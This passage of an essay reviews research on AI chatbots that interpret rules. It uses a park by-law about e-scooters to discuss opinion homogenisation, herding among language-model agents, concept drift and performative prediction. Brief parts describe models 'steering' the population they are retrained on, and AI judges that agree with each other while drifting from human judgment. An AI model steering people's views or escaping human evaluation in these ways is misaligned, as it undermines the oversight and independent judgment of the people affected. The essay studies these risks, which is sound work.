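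Models' output may be getting more varied, however. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected about 70 million factual claims from 27 models on 155 topics and found that the range of claims had grown substantially over three years. Every model still produced a narrower range than the first 40 pages of a Google search. Letting a model draw on retrieved web pages widened the range.

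None of this shows that people's readings have become more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most studies of this kind compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, and leave out people who write with AI help. A model that always answers "24 hours" makes people's readings more alike only if they adopt that answer.

### Evidence that points the other way

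In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Most of these people discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and energy, and their opinions became slightly *more* spread out, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The increase might be due to chance, because it did not differ significantly from the change in a control group that talked to a chatbot about travel (p = 0.07).

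Discussing the same proposals with other people at earlier events reduced the spread of opinions by 0.13 points, but talking to a chatbot did not bring opinions closer together. However, the chatbot conversations averaged only about ten minutes, and the study measured opinions on tax policy rather than readings of a rule.

People and AI can also produce more variety together than apart. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged participants in grids of 25 places. Some grids contained only people, some only GPT-4o, and some an equal mix. Every grid started with the same story, about a man who thinks he has lost his key until he hears his cat playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a participant in each place picked a neighbour's story and rewrote it.

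The AI-only stories were the most varied at first, but became more alike as they drifted towards stars and dreams. The human-only stories were the least varied on average because people kept John, the cat and the key. The stories from the mixed grids started about as varied as the human-only ones and ended as the most varied. In *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a larger follow-up with 1,363 people and 7,865 bots, people also wrote more varied stories in mixed groups than in human-only groups.

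These results show that people make each other more alike even without AI. But mixed groups probably did well because people kept parts of the old story while the AI kept adding new ones. The experiment also asked for creative elaboration, whereas a resident who asks about e-scooters wants an answer. If everyone gets the same plain yes, the AI adds nothing new. It would be more like the AI in the grid if it raised points residents had overlooked, such as the scooter's weight or a rider who can't walk far.

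### What is good about agreeing

If the park's wardens are as divided as the residents, two riders who meet different wardens will get different treatment 48% of the time. This is unfair to the one who has to turn back, whichever reading is better. It also makes planning difficult, because riders can't know before setting out whether they will be allowed through. For some rules, such as which side of a path to cycle on, it matters much more that everyone picks the same answer than which answer they pick.

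Most of these benefits depend on officials applying the rule the same way, so a town could have predictable enforcement while its residents still disagree widely about what the rule should mean. A council can vote to give every warden the same instruction without changing anyone's mind, and judges who lose a vote can publish a dissent.

This works less well where no official is involved. Most landlords and tenants never go to court, so they depend on having similar ideas about what notice is reasonable. If both sides accept a chatbot's answer of 24 hours, they may avoid a quarrel. But what is reasonable varies with the circumstances. A burst pipe might justify ten minutes' notice, and a routine inspection might call for a week. If everyone adopts 24 hours, a flexible standard has in effect become a fixed rule that nobody enacted. Patel and colleagues gave the models no circumstances, though,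 so the models might be more flexible when someone describes a leak.

### What a town could lose

Minority readings would decline first, as Catanzaro fears marginal legal claims will. Some deserve to disappear because they rest on a mistake, as when a chatbot corrects a resident who thinks that e-scooters can't go faster than a person walks. The loss is more serious when people hold a minority reading because they know something that others don't. For example, a parent may have seen several near misses on the path.

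A town will also find it easier to change a rule, for example after an e-scooter accident, if somebody can still argue for the other reading. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research suggesting that groups investigate a question better when a temporary diversity of opinion keeps them from settling on an answer too early. The diversity may not have to last if someone has written the arguments down, because a lawyer can revive a dissent decades after the judge who wrote it has died. It is therefore more worrying that AI summaries of cases can leave out dissenting opinions, as *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* warns.

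People who follow the same model also make the same mistakes, a problem that *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) discusses as algorithmic monoculture. Suppose five wardens have to decide whether the by-law applies on public holidays, and the question has a right answer. If each has a 70% chance of getting it right and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. If all five follow a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each warden becomes more accurate but the majority becomes less accurate. Real wardens' mistakes would overlap somewhat, so a majority of wardens working without the chatbot would be right less than 84% of the time. But if all the wardens make the same mistake, they also won't have a disagreement that prompts anyone to check.

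Whoever trains a widely used model gains influence over what rules mean in practice. Peter and colleagues don't think uniform output is bad in itself, since a model that becomes more accurate and less abusive will also give a smaller range of answers. But they worry that a few institutions, often private companies, will decide which views reach everyone else. For example, the 90 days that models typically allowed for immigrant detention could affect what people consider reasonable, even if nobody intended that answer.

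### Shared reasons or a shared source

Residents might give the same answer in a survey because they have all noticed how fast e-scooters go, or because they all asked one chatbot. The survey results would look the same, but the residents would have reached their answer independently only in the first case.

An experiment with music suggests how to tell the two groups apart. Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download those they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were split into eight separate communities, and each person saw only their own community's download counts. The success of the same song differed considerably between communities, whereas it would have been about equal if it depended only on merit. People were therefore partly following whatever had become popular early on.

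A researcher could do the same with the park rule. Several separate groups of residents would each use a chatbot, with some chatbots starting from one reading of the rule and others from the opposite reading. Another group would have no chatbot. If every group settled on the same reading, the residents would probably have found reasons that persuade people whichever reading they start with. If each group adopted its own chatbot's reading, the agreement within that group would only reflect the chatbot's influence.

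In the music experiment, people's early mistakes mattered less over time, as the songs that people liked when choosing alone caught up. AI agents may be worse at this. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment with 13 language models in place of people. When the models could see earlier recommendations, their choices moved away from their independent ones about nine times as far as people's had. When the list also ranked songs by popularity, they moved four times as far. The models were also less able to correct an early error. The comparison is rough, because the people heard the songs and the models only read the lyrics, but it gives a reason for concern if chatbots begin to look up each other's answers before they interpret a rule.

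There is some evidence that chatbots can spread good reasons as well as conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues found that all six models changed people's views in much the same way, which might only mean that the models had learned from similar text. But the changes also tended to match those in the earlier discussions between people who had read balanced material and questioned experts. No chatbot led those discussions, so a shared AI source can't easily explain the match. Hewitt and colleagues caution that people may reach the same opinion by different routes.

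Even when a chatbot is designed to make people think for themselves, it can be unclear whether it has steered them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance before a group discussion reconsidered their views more than people who reflected without it. The researchers acknowledge that this could be due to either careful thought or steering by the AI. One test would be to tell participants later that the AI had changed its answer, because someone who had adopted a reading for its reasons would have little cause to give it up.

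### Would it help to offer several readings?

An AI could present the main readings of a rule, with the arguments for each, and let the user choose. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* recommends this, along with labeling each reading with its assumptions. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody seems to have tested whether it keeps people's readings varied.

The nearest test used stories. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but with story ideas from ten different AI characters. This time, the stories of people who saw AI ideas were no more alike than those of people who worked alone. With only 97 stories, the experiment can't rule out a small effect, but one as large as Doshi and Hauser's seems unlikely. The narrowing they found may therefore have come from the similarity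 of the suggestions rather than from AI help itself.

An AI asked for several readings may still leave some out. When Kim and colleagues told models to vary their arguments as widely as possible, a typical model covered only about half of the arguments that human writers had made. All five models together covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that only one person had made. They also added many that no human writer had raised. So a list of readings from a chatbot could look complete while omitting the least common ones. Developers could reduce this problem by having the AI retrieve readings that people have defended, for example in dissenting judgments or the minutes of council meetings. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval widens the range of claims, which suggests that this could work.

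How the AI presents the readings probably matters too. The music experiment suggests that people follow popularity when they can see it, so telling them that 60% of residents call an e-scooter a vehicle might draw them toward that reading, even though including the figure might seem more honest. An AI might reduce this effect by giving the arguments first and the percentages only on request.

Offering more views can also lead to worse decisions. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people answered questions with known answers after seeing advice from several AIs. Advice from three AIs usually made them more accurate, even when the AIs disagreed. But when five AIs were almost evenly divided, people became uncertain and made poorer decisions. When a rule is unsettled, uncertainty may be the right response, at least for a resident who is forming an opinion. But a warden with a rider waiting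 at the gate needs a single answer, and it would be better to get it from the council than from whichever reading the chatbot lists first.

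## How does a reading that passed its check go out of date?

Suppose the council checks the chatbot before telling its wardens to use it. The council asks residents about e-scooters, finds that the chatbot gives the majority's answer, and records the result. The residents, the devices in the park and the chatbot can all change afterwards, but the record won't show these changes.

### What counts as drift

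Machine-learning researchers describe a classification task by how often each kind of case turns up and which label each kind should get. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) writes these as p(X) and p(y|X), where X is the case and y is its label. It uses "virtual drift" for a change in the mix of cases and "real drift" for a change in the labels that the same cases get.

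For example, the drift is only virtual if twice as many e-scooters enter the park one summer and residents judge them as before, but it is real if residents stop calling e-scooters vehicles. Cerqueira and colleagues use "concept drift" for both, but *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that the term sometimes refers only to real drift. This narrower sense is more useful for rules. It means that the set of cases people count as falling under a concept changes over time, so that old labels no longer fit.

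Virtual drift can still change a score. Suppose the AI agrees with 95% of residents about cars and 60% about e-scooters. If e-scooters rise from a tenth of the questions to half, average agreement falls from 91.5% to 77.5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Four ways for a validation to go out of date

New kinds of case can arise. When the first delivery robot enters the park, residents may read the rule exactly as they did before, but the council never asked them about robots. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this "expansionary" virtual drift and distinguishes it from a change in which rare cases become common. That second change can also make the council's check unreliable, because a check that included two mopeds among 100 devices taught the council very little about mopeds.

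People can also change their minds for their own reasons, for instance after a scooter injures a child. Sometimes their standards shift without any single event. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes in which people compared answers from two AI models and could reject both. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models that had stayed the same throughout. The average increase across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month, or about 17 points a year. Anyone who tracked only one of these models would have concluded that it was getting worse.

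People can change because of the AI, as when a resident adopts the chatbot's reading of the park rule. AI may also partly explain the rising standards, since people who have used better models may expect more from old ones. That would be a different kind of influence from adopting a model's answer.

Finally, the developer can replace the model. In Licato's story, a software patch changed how the robot guard applied the park rule, and the manufacturer warned that the patch was highly experimental. The robot's verdicts on mini-mopeds were so borderline that a tiny change in its network could have reversed any of them. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website may not know that the company has switched versions.

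### Why people's standards move

A rule that works well could change what people count as breaking it by making violations rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they would earlier have rejected. In further studies, people became more likely to see a face as threatening when threatening faces were rare, and to reject a research proposal as unethical when unethical proposals were rare.

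Warning people about the change didn't prevent the effect, and neither did paying them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue.

If cars and motorcycles stay out of the park, an e-scooter may be the most vehicle-like thing left in it. Residents who once ignored e-scooters might then start to object to them. An AI whose reading of the rule matched theirs when cars were common would now seem too lenient.

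Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) later found that when a category became rare, people widened it if nobody told them whether their answers were right, but became stricter about it if they got feedback. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a scanned bag. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, especially when they got feedback after every answer. Effects were larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

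Nobody can give a resident that kind of feedback on an unsettled case, which makes widening more likely. But if she guesses and then checks with a chatbot, she may treat its verdict as feedback. That could make her stricter about what counts as a vehicle, though these studies didn't test this.

The widening also seems to depend on what else people see. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. People who occasionally see a lorry in the park might therefore go on seeing e-scooters as harmless. Albrecht and Spektor also cite research that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not of men's, so it may not occur in everything people classify.

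Albrecht and Spektor then trained a neural network on cases in which one category became rare. Levari's participants had widened the concept as its examples became rare, but the network narrowed it and missed 39% of the rare category. The network was tiny and learned from correct labels, so a chatbot might behave differently. Still, a model and the people of a town could come to interpret a concept differently even while seeing exactly the same cases.

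People's criteria can change even during validation. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers use a tool that wrote automatic checks for an AI's output. The developers graded some of the output, and the tool selected the checks that best matched their grades. As they graded more examples, the developers redefined their criteria and added new ones, a pattern Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Several wanted to change earlier grades. When asked at the end whether the checks matched their grades, the developers gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

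Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but it could also happen with a rule. Someone working through 100 devices might decide at number 80 that weight matters, after judging the e-scooter without considering it. Her early labels would then be out of date by the time she finishes. Showing her the first 20 devices again at the end would reveal this with little extra work.

Later work found similar shifts over longer periods. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI answers drifted and disagreed across rounds, even after the researchers simplified the task. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, with one control idea in both. The researchers used the change in its rating to correct for the shift in standards, so that they wouldn't mistake more generous raters for a better AI.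 A single idea is a weak basis for such a correction, but most studies have no repeated control at all.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. Some performative predictions make themselves wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that reports a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it.

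A chatbot's reading of a rule could lead people to agree with it or to reject it. If the chatbot says that e-scooters are vehicles, some residents will adopt its answer. If it says they aren't, more riders may come to the park, and annoyed residents may decide that e-scooters are vehicles.

Developers usually assume that the data stay the same whichever model they release. Perdomo and colleagues instead let each model produce its own population of cases and labels. They then distinguish two kinds of model:

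- A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the population it has produced. Retraining it on that population gives back the same model.
- An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the population that it would produce itself.

This example adapts their biased coin to the town. Suppose 60% of residents would call an e-scooter a vehicle if they had no AI, and the AI reports a percentage rather than a plain yes. For every four points its figure is above 50%, one more resident in 100 says "vehicle". Developers first train the AI on people who haven't used it, so it reports 60%. The residents' share then rises to 62.5%. After retraining, the AI reports 62.5% and the share rises to about 63.1%. Both settle at about 63.3%, where retraining no longer changes the AI's figure because it exactly matches the residents' share.

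An AI that reported 70% would predict individual answers slightly better, even though the actual share would be 65%. The average squared error would fall from 0.232 to 0.230, because exaggerating the majority makes residents more alike and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

So the stable AI isn't the best predictor. But the "optimal" AI misreports what the town thinks, and few people would say it reads the rule better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that much of the research on performative prediction aims to find models that perform well on the populations they produce. For an AI that interprets rules, a developer would have to rule out steering before pursuing that goal.

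Stable models can be much worse than this. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that this guarantee is often too loose to help. They constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available. The model is a single number, and with suitable values each retraining shrinks it by a quarter. Each new version fits the latest data best, but performs worse on the data it then produces than the previous version did on the data it produced. The case is artificial, but it shows that developers can't assume repeated retraining leads to a good model.

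Perdomo and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that the same model always produces the same population, however long people have used it. But participants in the face experiment drifted further towards the network's bias the longer they worked with it, so a town's readings may keep changing after the chatbot has stopped changing.

### When the check still passes

At the first check, 60% of residents call the e-scooter a vehicle, and the chatbot agrees with them. Over the next three years, residents get used to e-scooters, and only 35% would now call one a vehicle unprompted. But half of all residents have started to repeat the chatbot's answer. Of every 100 people in a new survey, 50 say "vehicle" because the chatbot does, and 35% of the other 50 say it for themselves:

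50 + 0.35 × 50 = 67.5

Agreement in the survey seems to have risen from 60% to 67.5%, while agreement with judgments formed without exposure to the chatbot has fallen by 25 points. A council that looks only at the survey would conclude that the chatbot had improved.

This is the inflation of agreement described earlier, but here it also hides a change. As long as half of the residents repeat the chatbot, each point of change among unexposed residents moves the survey by only half a point. The result would fall below the original 60% only if fewer than 20% of unexposed residents agreed, and it could never fall below 50%. If only a third of residents repeated the answer, the survey would find 56.7%. The council would then see a small decline, with a majority still supporting the reading.

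The chatbot in this example is stable but not the best available, even by the council's own measure. If developers retrain it to give the majority's answer in the survey, it will keep answering "vehicle". Yet 65% of unexposed residents would agree with a chatbot that said "not a vehicle", and if half of the town repeated that answer instead, a survey would find 82.5% agreement. The council can't learn this by surveying people who live with the present chatbot. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces never give developers a reason to change it.

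Nor does the survey show that "vehicle" has become the town's own reading, since half of the residents only repeat the chatbot's answer.

### Frozen and retrained models

A frozen model, which its developer no longer changes, will keep giving the answer "vehicle". If the people who repeat that answer would otherwise think like their neighbours, the model keeps in use a reading that nearly two-thirds of the town's residents would reject on their own. This might be useful for an old contract, whose words should keep their original meaning, but it is harder to defend for a park rule that residents apply every day.

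*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a developer could update a frozen model by changing its written instructions. In 1,000 health conversations, the researchers reversed only the criterion that an AI judge was supposed to use to grade each answer. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% did with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria, which another model wrote and the researchers checked by hand, may not have been exact opposites of the originals. A newer chatbot might also do better with a direct instruction such as "e-scooters are allowed".

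A retrained model's answer depends on whose judgments the developer uses. If the developer trains it on judgments from people who haven't seen its answer, it will follow the residents in switching to "not a vehicle". It will keep its old answer if the developer uses the survey, because the survey responses repeat that answer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the second case as the usual one, in which a model influences the data that developers later use to retrain it.

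Developers could reduce this problem by recording whether each person had seen the AI's answer. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats an outcome as depending on both the case and the prediction people received. With such records, developers could try to estimate how residents would answer without the chatbot. But the records would not show who had heard the chatbot's reading from someone else.

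### Safeguards and their costs

No single safeguard covers all four ways for a validation to go out of date.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Nothing by itself, but it forces a new check | Repeated surveys |
| Old borderline cases, put again to unexposed people | People's own changes, and the AI's influence if exposed people answer too | Finding unexposed people |
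| Statistical drift alarm | New kinds of case; changes of mind only with fresh, independent labels | False alarms and labelling |
| Check at each model update | Changes in the model's readings | Low, except where versions disagree |
| Recorded arguments | Readings whose reasons no longer hold, and new cases that the reasons don't fit | Writing and reviewing the arguments |

How soon a validation should expire depends on how fast readings change. If support for "vehicle" among unexposed people fell steadily from 60% to 35% over three years, it would lose its majority after about 14 months. Yearly checks of unexposed people would find about 52% support the first time and 43% the second, so the chatbot would give the minority reading for about ten months before a check revealed the change.

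More frequent checks need larger samples because each must detect a smaller change. For an 80% chance of detecting the first year's fall, the council would need about 550 people in each poll, compared with about 140 to detect the fall over two years. A small town may not have 550 unexposed people to ask. Its council could instead let a validation expire early when something relevant happens, such as a serious accident or a new national law on e-scooters.

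The council can ask about the same devices every year, which gives it a fixed reference. In the study of "both are bad" votes, the researchers used pairs of unchanged models as the reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in voters' standards from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted this change. This reduced the average apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

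The council could do something similar by putting the same cases to unexposed residents and to everyone else. In the worked example, support among unexposed residents falls to 35% while support in the general survey rises to 67.5%, which suggests the chatbot is influencing opinion. Finding unexposed people gets harder each year. The council would also have to keep the cases private so that developers don't train on them, and add cases about new devices each year.

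Most drift alarms track how often a model's answers turn out to be wrong, and go off when errors become significantly more common. In the town, such an alarm would miss the drift if the labels came from the general survey, because the chatbot's apparent error rate would fall from 40% to 32.5%.

Other alarms monitor only the cases and need no labels. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 alarms on seven real datasets with known changes inserted. One alarm that monitors only the cases ranked first at detecting when the features of each case suddenly switched places. It was among the worst, with an average rank of 13.1, when the researchers left the cases unchanged and gave one class a new label. The town would make this second kind of change if it decided overnight that e-scooters were not vehicles.

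An alarm of this kind could still detect a sudden wave of questions about delivery robots, and it would take few resources to run. But most of the alarms did worse when the researchers introduced a change gradually, which is probably how people's use of a word changes. The experiments also supplied the correct label immediately after every answer, whereas a council may wait months for a survey. A more sensitive alarm would detect changes sooner but give more false alarms, each of which could mean another survey.

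Before each model update, a developer can run the old and new models on the same borderline cases and list the ones where their verdicts differ. Making the list takes no human labels, and people need to judge only the cases on it. The comparison won't reveal a reading that residents have abandoned if both versions still apply it.

Scoring the new version against old labels can also give the wrong result. If it classifies e-scooters as non-vehicles, its answer contradicts the old 60% majority and it looks worse than its predecessor, even though 65% of unexposed residents now agree with that answer. Replacing human judges with AI models would save money, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models that evaluate each other can come to agree with each other while moving away from human judgment.

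Licato proposes keeping the arguments behind each interpretation, so that when an argument fails, people can find the interpretations that depended on it. Suppose the town recorded that e-scooters count as vehicles because they go too fast for a path full of toddlers. If rental companies later limit their scooters to walking pace inside the park, the argument no longer applies to those scooters, and the council can reconsider without waiting for a survey. The council can also apply the recorded argument to a delivery robot by asking whether the robot is fast enough to be dangerous.

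The record won't show when people change their minds without explaining why, or when residents are repeating the chatbot. But if the only recorded argument is that the chatbot said so, the council knows that the reading has no independent support. The record could also mislead the council if the stated reason was never people's real reason. For example, residents who complained about speed might still object to slow scooters because they dislike having them in the park.

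Revising a reading can conflict with the consistency that Licato also asks for. A rider who paid a fine last year may reasonably ask why her neighbour can now ride through. If the argument was recorded, the council can at least tell her what has changed.
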